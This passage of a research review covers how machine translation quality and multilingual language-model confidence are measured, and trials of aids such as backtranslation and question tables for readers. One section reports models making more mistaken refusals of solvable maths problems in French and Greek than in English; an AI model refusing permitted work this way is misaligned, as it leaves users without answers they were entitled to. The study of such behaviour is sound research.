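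*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a dataset based on human translations of COVID-19 information. Its makers altered the translations in eight ways and classed each change as minor or critical, according to its possible real-world effect. A useful evaluator has to score the two classes differently. Otherwise, a cut-off strict enough to catch most of the critical errors would also reject many translations with only minor ones.

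*Penalizing Length* (2025) reports encouraging results from a test that inserted major and minor accuracy and fluency errors into translations from English into German and Chinese. Accuracy errors changed the scores more than fluency errors did in both systems tested, one of which was an earlier version of MetricX. The paper notes that the people who produced the training data disagreed more about fluency errors, which makes those errors harder to learn.

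So trained systems' scores reflect more than how well a translation reads, at least in two languages with a lot of training data. But a system can lower its score sharply for the accuracy errors it detects and still miss many others, and errors planted by researchers may be easier to detect than those a good translation system makes. The same study found that the systems gave longer translations worse scores, even when those translations contained no errors. A careful translation of a full consent form could therefore score worse than one of a single line from it.

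### What changed in 2026

Language models have since become much better at this task. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces results from WMT's 2026 evaluation in eight translation directions. For single passages, the evaluation measured how closely differences between an evaluator's scores matched differences between human scores. Without a reference translation, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.735. With one, chrF scored 0.601 and the largest xCOMET model 0.540. COMETKiwi scored 0.426.

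In 2025, chrF matched human judgments of single passages better than any prompted language model the organisers tried. We can't directly compare the 2025 and 2026 scores because WMT changed both the measure and the set of languages. Within the 2026 test, though, the best language models were well ahead without needing a human translation. The results Tencent selected don't include a model that sees only the translation, so they don't show how well a model would have scored by judging fluency alone.

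The Hunyuan team also built an evaluator, TransRubric, which prompts a language model to find errors using a checklist. They compared it with ten annotators majoring in English, using 651 translations between Chinese and English. TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, against 54.7% for the average annotator. The correct answers came from the annotators' own scores, as revised by experts, which should have favoured the annotators. Still, TransRubric did not do much better than chance, perhaps because many translations were close in quality.

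The team also stresses that TransRubric is more consistent than the annotators. Its scores for the same translation typically varied by about 3 points across ten runs, while scores from ten different annotators varied by about 16. But every run uses the same software, which may miss a dropped negation each time.

Locating an error exactly is harder than scoring a passage. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) summarises WMT's 2025 results on marking errors. The measure, F1, is high only if the software marks most of the characters that human annotators marked and few others. The best systems scored between 9% and 13%. Human annotators scored only 47% against each other, so disagreement about where errors begin and end explains only part of the software's poor result. A highlighted word in a translation is therefore much weaker evidence of an error than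 it may appear.

### Languages with few human scores

Few human scores exist for most languages, so developers have little data on which to train evaluators. WMT's 2025 evaluation included Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Lavie and colleagues list poor agreement with human judgments in low-resource languages as another major weakness of current evaluators.

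Scores also don't mean the same thing in every language. *XQ-MEval* (2026) built translations of controlled quality in several languages and ran nine metrics on them. Translations of equal quality received different scores depending on the language. An app that shows a warning whenever a score falls below 0.8 could therefore warn Spanish readers too often and readers of another language hardly ever. The paper proposes rescaling the scores for each language, which requires test translations of known quality in that language.

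Tencent's figures show how uncertain automatic scores can be. The team graded many models with TransRubric and GEMBA, another prompted evaluator, and gave both human translations for comparison. For translation between Chinese and 32 other languages, GPT-6.1 Sol got 94 from TransRubric and 91 from GEMBA. For translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese, it got 92 from TransRubric and 72 from GEMBA. Its score fell by 2 points on one evaluator and 19 on the other, so it is unclear whether the model translates these five languages almost as well as the others or much worse.

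TransRubric and GEMBA also rank the models differently. On these languages, TransRubric scores DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with step-by-step reasoning, more than 8 points above Tencent's largest model, while GEMBA scores it about 2 points below. DeepSeek's model is also one of the two judges that produce TransRubric's scores, and it may score its own writing too highly. Only people who read Tibetan, Uyghur and the other languages could tell which evaluator is more accurate.

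### Checking a translation with questions

*AskQE* checks a translation with questions about the facts in the source instead of making a single overall judgment. A language model writes the questions and answers each one twice, once from the source and once from the translation after another system has translated it back into the source language. Differing answers suggest that the translation changed something.

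Suppose the clinic's message is "You do not need to fast before the test. Bring your insurance card." The Spanish version again omits the "no", and backtranslation gives "You need to fast before the test. Bring your insurance card." The answer to "Do you need to fast?" is "no" in the source and "yes" in the backtranslation. The answer to "What should you bring?" is the same in both. The whole check is in English, so the clinic's staff can follow it without knowing Spanish.

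The researchers also turn the answers into a score:

$$\text{AskQE}(Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(A_i^{\text{source}}, A_i^{\text{back}})$$

Here $Y$ is the translation, $N$ is the number of questions, and $D$ measures how similar the two answers to a question are, from 0 to 1. In the example, the two similarities are 0 and 1, so the score is 0.5. If the message were longer and only one of ten questions had mismatched answers, the score would be 0.9, although the error would be just as serious. *AskQE* also offers the option of listing the mismatched answers, which avoids this problem.

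The choice of similarity measure also matters. The researchers tried several, including word overlap. The answers "no need to fast" and "need to fast" have a word overlap of 6/7, or 0.86, so the missing "no" again lowers the score only slightly.

Ki and colleagues used the method in a trial with people who knew little Spanish. Llama 3 70B wrote and answered the questions, and Google Translate did the backtranslation. The software showed each pair of answers side by side, in orange if they were the same or nearly so and in blue if they differed. Each passage had only 2.65 questions on average, and the method would miss an error in any detail they didn't cover. It might also miss anything the translation added, because the questions were based on the source text.

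Checking a translation with questions can also miss a change of emphasis. Virginia's "no es necesaria" would probably be translated back into English as "the vaccine is not necessary". A language model asked "Is the vaccine required?" would answer "no" from both the original and the backtranslation, so the check would find nothing wrong. An editor who read the backtranslation would be more likely to notice the problem.

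### Is a good round trip proof of a good translation?

Question-based checking and the translation scores in Burkert and colleagues' M-GATE both depend on backtranslation. People have used backtranslation to check translations since at least 1970.

Burkert and colleagues cite the standard objection, which Somers made in 2005, that a faithful round trip doesn't guarantee that the translation in the middle is faithful. Suppose software translates "Stay home if you feel under the weather" word for word into Spanish, as "si se siente bajo el clima". This means nothing to a Spanish speaker, but a word-for-word translation back gives perfect English. A system that left the whole sentence in English would also pass the round-trip test.

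A bad round trip doesn't prove that the first translation was bad either, because the error may have occurred when the text was translated back. This is most likely in low-resource languages, where systems are weak in both directions. In question-based checking, the language model may also misread one of the texts.

Burkert and colleagues reply to Somers by citing a 2010 study by Aiken and Park, in which the quality of round-trip translations correlated with people's ratings of the one-way translations. That correlation is a good reason to use round trips to compare systems or languages over many sentences, where false alarms and missed errors partly average out, but it gives much less assurance about a single sentence. The study also predates neural translation, and a neural system may turn a garbled sentence into smooth English by filling in a likely meaning.

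M-GATE's validation doesn't resolve Somers's objection, because neither the linguists nor the language models saw the intermediate translations. To test the objection, bilingual readers would have to rate those translations, including those in the smallest languages.

The objection is strongest for clumsy or overly literal output, which a second translation can tidy up. Back-translation works better on sentences that are fluent but wrong. "Necesita ayunar antes del análisis" has one clear meaning, and any competent system will translate it as an instruction to fast. An English speaker who compares that with the original can see the error, even though the Spanish reads fluently. Using a different system to translate back should help, because a single system may make the same mistake in both directions and so hide it.

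## Model confidence in different languages

Quality estimation needs a source text, so it can't check a chatbot's answer to a question. But the model computes a probability for each word it writes, and those probabilities might indicate when it is guessing. If a model's confidence were lower in the languages where it makes more mistakes, a chatbot could warn readers of those languages, even when its answers are fluent.

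### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

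$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 right. Its ECE is 0. In another language, it answers with a confidence of 0.7 and gets 40 right, so its ECE is 0.3. Its confidence fell by only 0.1, while its accuracy fell by 0.4.

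Now suppose the developer thinks a wrong answer does 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Answering is then worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 0.6, so the chatbot shows every answer with a confidence above 0.6 and otherwise says it doesn't know. All 200 answers pass. English speakers get 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which by the developer's measure is a net benefit of 80 − 1.5 × 20 = 50. Speakers of the second language get 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, for a net benefit of 40 − 1.5 × 60 = −50, so they would be better off without the chatbot. A threshold of 0.75 would prevent that harm, but only by withholding every answer in the second language, including the 40 right ones.

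A developer who had measured the gap could subtract 0.3 from every score in the second language. The ECE would drop to 0, but every answer would then have a confidence of 0.4, and a reader still couldn't tell the 40 right answers from the 60 wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence scores separate the two, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. A warning on a particular answer depends on a good AUROC, while a general notice that the model is weak in Yoruba needs only a test of its accuracy in Yoruba.

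### Where confidence scores come from

Researchers obtain confidence scores in several ways, and some need access that ordinary users of closed models lack.

- They can read the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, or to the letter it picked in a multiple-choice test. Anyone who runs an open model can do this. With a closed model, it depends on whether the company exposes the numbers, and chat apps generally don't.
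- They can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Any user can do this, but it is slow, and a model may repeat the same mistake every time.
- They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether an answer is right. This requires the model itself and a set of answers that someone has already marked.
- They can ask the model to state how sure it is, in words or as a number. Any user can do this too.

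Another method, P(True), involves asking the model whether its own answer is true and measuring the probability it assigns to the word "True". Any user could ask this question, but the score comes from token probabilities rather than the model's written reply.

### Confidence outside English

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured token-probability confidence in eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for four of them on a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages.

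| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Outside English, ECE was higher in seven of the eight families and AUROC was lower in all eight. Confidence is therefore less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones in the languages where readers most need it.

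ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. Llama 3 was underconfident outside English. Aya, which was built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, averaging 77% confidence but only 49% accuracy on the exam. If two chatbots gave only answers above the same confidence threshold, the one based on Llama 3 would withhold good answers in languages other than English, while the one based on Aya would let bad answers through.

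In Yoruba, both models were close to guessing among the four options, with Llama 3 answering 27% of questions correctly and Aya 26%. Llama 3's low confidence reflected its low accuracy, with an ECE of only 0.08, compared with 0.30 for Aya.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Llama 3 got 23% of the Chinese questions right, with an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.51. Given those figures, its Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong) should be about 0.35, but the paper gives 0.196. The size of Llama 3's calibration gap is therefore uncertain, and the consistent drop in AUROC is the more reliable result.

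### The effect of instruction tuning

A newly trained model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, most of them in English or other high-resource languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three small models this way and measured their calibration before and after. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, the models' confidence rose but their accuracy stayed the same.

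The table gives ECE on Global-MMLU, averaged over 42 languages, after tuning on one of the instruction sets.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

Tuning raised Gemma's average accuracy from 33% to 37%, far too little to justify the increase in confidence. Tuning affected the two larger models much less. The choice of tuning data also mattered, since a different instruction set raised Gemma's ECE only to 0.185.

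Training normally pushes a model toward a probability of 100% for the next word of each example. Label smoothing lowers that target. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is about 90%, and the rest is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, so training rewards extreme confidence less. The method requires no text in the low-resource languages, and it changed accuracy on Global-MMLU by no more than 0.3 points.

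The results were less consistent on a second, harder exam in 29 languages, where tuning slightly improved Mistral's calibration and smoothing barely helped Llama. Huang and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the effect was by far the largest on Gemma, the smallest of them. Frontier models go through much longer and more varied tuning, so they may not have the same problem to the same degree.

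### Confidence in the inner layers

A model processes text in a series of layers, 32 in the smaller Llama 3, and normally only the last produces the output. Zhou and colleagues applied the output step to every layer to see how much probability each gave to the answer the model finally chose. In English, calibration kept improving up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a little before the last layer, from about layer 24 in Llama 3, and then got worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, while English-centred training has shaped the last layer's output. Their results fit that explanation but don't test it directly.

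They then built a confidence score for each language by averaging across the layers that were better calibrated than the final layer. On the exam, this cut Llama 3's ECE from 0.224 to 0.060 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73, so the new scores also identified wrong answers better. For Aya, ECE fell from 0.244 to 0.114, but AUROC stayed at 0.68. The method also worked on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

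Some of the gains on free-form answers are smaller than they look. On maths problems in Bengali, Llama 3 was right 18% of the time, and one measure of its confidence had an ECE of 0.66 at the last layer and 0.016 at the best layer. But the researchers picked that layer after seeing the results. In a language where a model is nearly always wrong, a layer that gives every answer a low score will have an excellent ECE, even if its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers chose layers using separate questions, ECE outside English fell from 0.384 to 0.193 on the maths problems and from 0.257 to 0.211 on quiz questions. In English, it rose slightly on both.

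Choosing layers for a language requires marked answers in that language, which are scarce for the languages where a warning is most needed. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tried to do without them by training a probe only on a model's French answers and using it on answers in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The table compares the probe with Qwen3 8B's stated confidence on quiz questions that the model answered in its own words.

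| Language | Answers right (%) | Probe, AUROC | Probe, ECE | Stated confidence, AUROC | Stated confidence, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 18 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Russian | 13 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Japanese | 12 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The probe trained on French answers had an AUROC of 0.82 in French and separated right from wrong answers about as well in Spanish and Russian. It did much worse in Japanese, although a probe trained on Japanese answers reached about 0.87, so the model's internal numbers contained a good signal there but the French probe missed much of it. Token probabilities ranked the Japanese answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but greatly overstated how often they were right, with an ECE of 0.56.

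P(True) had an ECE between 0.12 and 0.19 in these three languages, which made it seem well calibrated. But its ECE almost equaled the model's accuracy, as would happen if P(True) gave nearly every answer a probability close to zero. In Spanish, its AUROC was 0.30, so it tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

All six languages have plenty of text online, and most are European. Kyriakou and colleagues expect the probe to do worse in languages that are less like French or rarer in the training data. They tested only models with 8 billion parameters.

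### The language of the check

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tests how ten open models judge their own answers in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. It separately varies the language of the question, the language the model is asked to answer in, and the language of the instruction to judge the answer.

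Changing only the language of the checking instruction, while keeping the answers the same, moved expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 0.04. That is small next to the overall ECE of 0.27 to 0.37, but confidence in a single answer could change far more. One correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. The researchers kept the words "True" and "False" in English throughout, which may have contributed to these differences. A confidence score that depends this much on an instruction readers don't see is not reliable enough to print beside an answer.

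The study also shows how marking errors can distort calibration research. On the multiple-choice exam, an LLM judge marked 66% of a sample of answers correct, while human reviewers accepted 38%. Using the judge's marks would have shrunk the measured accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 20 points to 4. A judge that accepts too many wrong answers also makes an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is. Yeom and colleagues therefore checked the chosen options against the answer key instead.

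### Passing questions to a larger model

A service could pass low-confidence questions to a stronger, more expensive model instead of warning the reader. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with three pairs of open models. The smaller model in each pair had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the larger had 3 to 4 billion. They measured confidence as the gap in probability between the smaller model's first and second choices.

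Low confidence is useful here only if it identifies the mistakes that the larger model would correct. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.71 for sorting texts by topic and 0.61 for reading comprehension, but only 0.51 for exam questions that require knowledge and reasoning. Even in the most confident fifth of their exam answers, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. They got only 15% to 21% of all the exam questions right, so they had little knowledge to base their confidence on. A stronger model might do better, but exam questions are also the closest of the three tasks to what people ask chatbots.

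When the researchers ranked questions in all four languages together and handed off the half with the lowest confidence, some languages got much more help than others, with gaps of up to 30 percentage points. English got the least help in five of the nine combinations of model and task, whereas it would have got the most if models were simply overconfident in their weaker languages. On average, the small models handed off 44% of English questions and 51% to 53% of those in the other languages. Their confidence tended to fall where they were weaker, as it must for confidence to work as a warning, though Bangla got the least help in three of the nine combinations. Giving every language the same quota removed the inequality and reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

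### Confidence stated in words

For people who use a closed model through an app, the model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but it is often a poor one. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models judged how difficult texts were to read and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Average confidence, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 for English texts and 0.77 for others. Ratings rarely fell below 7 out of 9 even for Greek textbooks, on which the models did badly. As in the example with two languages, confidence was lower where the models did worse, but not by nearly enough.

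A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with its internal signals. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), models translated text and stated their confidence in each word. This confidence did not correlate significantly with the uncertainty in the models' probabilities, although it was about as well calibrated as the probability of the chosen word.

Frontier models vary widely in how well they state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) asked 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103, compared with 0.25 for always stating 50%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing. The test compares kinds of task, such as spatial reasoning and precise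 arithmetic, rather than languages. Even accurate statements of doubt help only if readers act on them, and Rathi and colleagues' Japanese participants often relied on hedged answers anyway.

### Saying "I don't know"

A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), abstention includes replies such as "I don't know", expressions of strong uncertainty, and replies that point out a problem with the question. Readers can understand all of these without technical access or knowledge of probability.

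Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, studied when models decline to answer in English, French and Greek. They used 313 maths problems and 1,102 altered versions made unsolvable by missing or contradictory information. They trained a probe to tell from a model's internal numbers whether a problem was solvable. A single probe for all three languages did at least as well as separate ones, so the languages shared much of the signal, though the signal was somewhat weaker in Greek for most models.

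The models often tried to solve the impossible problems anyway. Gemma 4 31B's written replies agreed with the probe on only 27% of impossible problems in English and 29% in Greek. Agreement rose to 76% in English and 79% in Greek when the prompt explicitly allowed the model to call a problem unsolvable.

It also led models to reject more problems they could have tried to solve. The Gemma and Qwen models made these mistaken refusals more often in French and Greek than in English. A version of Llama adapted to Greek declined more often in Greek, both rightly and wrongly. A developer who set the prompt using only English tests might not notice that Greek speakers were getting more needless refusals. Abstaining correctly is also easier in maths, because the flaw is in the problem's text, whereas nothing in a question about a medicine shows that the model never learned the dose.

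More elaborate methods use further questions to the model to determine whether it should answer. *CausalAbstain* (2025), which covers languages from Italian to Nepali, compares methods that need between 2 and 10 requests to the model per question. These methods can work on closed models, but the extra requests multiply the cost of each answer.

Some recent models often decline to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for hard questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the test's makers collected them. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and unsure on 55.2%. If it got the rest right, it answered about 45% of the questions and was wrong on about 27% of those. Declining this often is much safer than guessing at everything, but an average over 12 languages doesn't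 show whether the model declined more often in the languages where it knew less.

Developers can also shift this balance from one version to the next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. Unlike an earlier Anthropic card, this one has no separate section on factual honesty in several languages. The change could affect languages differently, because each extra answer is more likely to be wrong in languages where the model knows less.

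## Trials of aids and warnings for readers

Quality scores and confidence figures help readers only if they lead to better decisions. In 2025, Ki and colleagues tested four aids on Americans who knew little or no Spanish. Participants imagined they had read official COVID-19 guidance in English and wanted to pass on a machine translation to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translations, they said whether it was safe to share as it was or needed a bilingual person to review it first, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the same translation with an aid and answered again.

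### Four aids for sharing a translation

Each participant had one kind of aid throughout:

- Error highlights coloured the Spanish words that the xCOMET software had marked as wrong, with a different colour for each level of severity.
- An explanation by Llama 3 70B assessed the translation in two sentences or so.
- A backtranslation by Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- A question table set answers based on the English original beside answers based on the backtranslation.

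Ki and colleagues recruited 73 people and excluded one who failed both attention checks, which left 18 in each group. The Spanish was largely good because they used human translations, though most contained a planted error. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the 20 translations safe to share. Five of those had no error and five had a minor one, such as a misspelling. Nine of the ten unsafe translations had a critical error, most often an altered meaning.

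Besides accuracy, the researchers calculated confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA):

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{c_i}{5}$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions, $s_i$ is +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is the person's confidence. A wrong decision counts as −1 at a confidence of 5 but only −0.2 at a confidence of 1.

| Aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | CWA before | CWA after | Right decisions turned wrong (%) |
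|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 16.7 |
| Model explanation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.232 | 0.353 | 21.2 |
| Backtranslation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 0.188 | 0.388 | 12.0 |
| Question table | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.282 | 0.488 | 11.8 |

The last column includes only decisions that were right at first. As a share of all decisions, the figures are 10.0%, 13.3%, 7.2% and 7.8%.

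Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points with either backtranslation or the question table, 6 with the explanation and 5 with highlights. All the gains except the one from highlights were statistically significant. The paper's text gives larger figures, such as 18.7% for backtranslation, because it divides each gain by the starting accuracy, but its average gain of 8.32% is in percentage points.

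The question table group ended with the highest accuracy, but it also started with the highest and improved no more than the backtranslation group. Its lead over the explanation group is also less certain than the paper suggests. The standard errors in that comparison are about what 360 independent decisions would give, but the 360 decisions in each group came from only 18 people, who made 20 each. The 95% intervals in the appendix, apparently based on each person's average, are wider and overlap a good deal, at 0.683 to 0.847 for the question table and 0.631 to 0.756 for the explanation.

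The CWA figures also need careful interpretation, because anyone who is right more than half the time can raise their score just by becoming more confident. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.12 if they always give a confidence of 3, and 0.20 if they always give 5.

### Highlights on text the reader can't read

An English speaker who sees a red word in a Spanish sentence knows that something may be wrong there, but can't tell what the word means, whether the mistake matters, or whether the software has raised a false alarm. One participant called the highlights useless for this reason. The highlights group also reported the most mental effort, 4.94 out of 7, compared with about 4 in the other groups. When the AI detected no errors, participants saw a message saying so, but they couldn't tell whether it had missed any.

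Highlighting text the reader understands may not be enough. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, had English speakers write messages for translation into Czech or Estonian, and highlighted the English words that seemed to be causing errors. These highlights didn't help either. But the software chose the words poorly, scoring at most 0.37 out of 1 on a measure of how well it identified faulty words, so the trial doesn't show whether accurate highlights would help.

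### Why bad translations got through

Ki and colleagues also report results separately for the translations that were safe to share and those that were not.

| Aid | Good translations confirmed (%) | Bad translations caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 50.9 |
| Error highlights | 75.3 | 54.6 |
| Model explanation | 70.9 | 68.1 |
| Backtranslation | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| Question table | 84.8 | 68.7 |

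Before they had any aid, participants approved 73% of the good translations and 49% of the bad ones. They approved 61% overall, though only half were good. A person who tends to approve translations will do well on good ones and badly on bad ones, even if she can hardly tell them apart.

Participants mostly kept their first decisions after seeing the aids. Of the 83 times someone in the question table group had approved a bad translation, they still approved it 44 times after seeing the table. A reader can confirm a good translation just by seeing that the two English versions match, but to catch a bad one, she needs an aid that exposes the error, and she has to notice it and decide that it matters. The difference may be a single word. One participant said the colours in the table helped with slight differences, such as "mild" in one answer and "severe" in the other.

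With the explanation, participants caught about as many bad translations as with the question table, but they also rejected more good ones. They reversed 31 correct approvals, compared with 10 in the backtranslation group. An explanation may include criticisms of style as well as meaning, and a reader who knows no Spanish can't tell which are serious. Participants still rated the explanation as helpful as backtranslation, at 4.39 out of 5. Explanations from a stronger model than Llama 3 might mislead people less.

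Half the translations in the trial were bad, a far higher share than most users of a good translator would see. If only 50 in 1,000 were bad and people with a question table performed as they did in the trial, they would send 34 of the bad translations to a bilingual reviewer and share the other 16. They would also send the reviewer 144 good ones, so about four in five of the translations reviewed would be fine.

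### Backtranslation in two earlier trials

Backtranslation improved decisions in this trial, but two earlier ones had less favourable results. Zouhar and colleagues gave 52 people screenshots of web forms with a request filled in, such as a note to a hotel. Participants wrote the request in English in their own words, saw it translated, and could reword it until satisfied. The software offered different combinations of backtranslation, highlights and suggested paraphrases. Backtranslation raised participants' confidence in the result by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers of Czech and Estonian found no significant improvement in the translations.

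Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese versions, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. They first judged the translations without help. Then 35 of them judged the same translations again with backtranslations, and the other 30 with a label based on an automatic quality score. The label rated the translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it.

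With the labels, the physicians' confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 0.112 to 0.196. With backtranslation, it rose only from 0.079 to 0.086. But backtranslation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. One mistranslated sentence contained instructions on which antibiotics to take and how often, and 94% of the backtranslation group withheld it, compared with 53% of the label group. For a sentence about surgeons having drained the patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the translations to pose at least a moderate clinical risk. The software put two of those in the best category and five in the middle one, so a physician who trusted the labels would have had little reason to worry about most of them.

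The label group did better on accurate translations and the backtranslation group on inaccurate ones. Backtranslation seems to have made physicians stricter about all translations, which would explain why their overall score hardly changed. This strictness may be preferable in a hospital, because a patient who gets a wrong sheet may take the wrong dose, while one who doesn't get a correct sheet loses a written reminder. However, the physicians rated their confidence in using the backtranslation tool in clinical work at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the labels.

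The task probably explains much of the difference between these trials. Zouhar and colleagues' participants had to repair a translation by rewording the English, which is harder than rejecting a translation. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", which the software translated with the Czech word for an Englishman, and fixed it by writing "English language". Another changed "has expired" to "is out of date", and the Czech got worse. When people had only backtranslation to guide them, rewording improved the match between the translation and their own English by 0.33 points out of 5. But it also made their English less faithful to the original request by 0.24 points, and the net gain was not significant. There was also little to improve, because the translations averaged 4.19 out of 5 overall, while the other two trials used many more faulty translations.

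Backtranslation helped Ki and colleagues' participants confirm good translations but apparently made physicians doubt them, perhaps because the texts differed. The good Spanish versions were human translations with at most a small flaw, so their backtranslations were probably close to the original English. The physicians' medical sentences were translated into Chinese and back by Google Translate. Some adequate Chinese translations may have produced odd English, which a cautious physician would take as a sign of error.

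### Readers who know only the translation's language

In all three trials, participants could read the original and were deciding what to send to someone else. The neighbour or patient who receives the translation can't read the original language, so a backtranslation into it is useless to her.

Ki and colleagues describe how the other aids would need to change for her. Highlights would mark words she understands, so they might work better for her than they did for English speakers. The explanation would have to be in her language, and so would the answers in the question table that are based on the original. Producing those answers would require another translation, which could repeat the first one's mistake. Ki and colleagues leave testing these versions to future work.

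*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) reviews aids that don't require the reader to know the source language well. In some studies, highlighting key words in both the source and the translation helped people understand difficult translations. In others, people benefited from seeing translations by two different systems. If a patient reads in one translation that she needs to fast before a test and in the other that she doesn't, she won't know which is right, but she'll have a reason to call the clinic. The experiments cited in the review as evidence that a second translation helps date from 2014 and 2015, before neural translation became standard. Current systems may share more of their mistakes, which would make agreement between two translations less reassuring.

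### Warning that a model is weaker in a language

All of these aids would need to be adapted before they could check a chatbot's answer to a question. The simplest alternative is a notice that the model makes more mistakes in the user's language than in English. It might help people who have seen the model do well in English and expect the same in other languages, as the bilingual writers in Biswas and colleagues' study may have done. No one appears to have published a trial of such a notice.

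The closest evidence comes from general warnings in English. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 Americans answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants then saw advice from GPT-4o, much of it wrong, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The researchers compared how often people followed advice that improved their answers with how often they followed advice that didn't. The reminder significantly improved the ratio between the two on the logic questions but not on the jars.

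The same reminder appeared under right and wrong advice, so participants couldn't use it to tell which advice to doubt. It probably made them recheck the reasoning, which they could do because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out factual questions, which people can't solve by reasoning. A question about the dose of a medicine is factual, so a reminder may do little for a Yoruba speaker who asks one unless it also includes where to check the answer.

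People may also stop noticing a warning that is always there. Bo and colleagues raise this concern about their own reminder, because each participant saw it only four times. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, found no significant effect of where a disclaimer appeared, and some respondents took the warning as a sign of honesty. Developers would also have to test the wording in each language, because Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese speakers were fairly willing to act on answers that sounded unsure.

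### Stating an error rate

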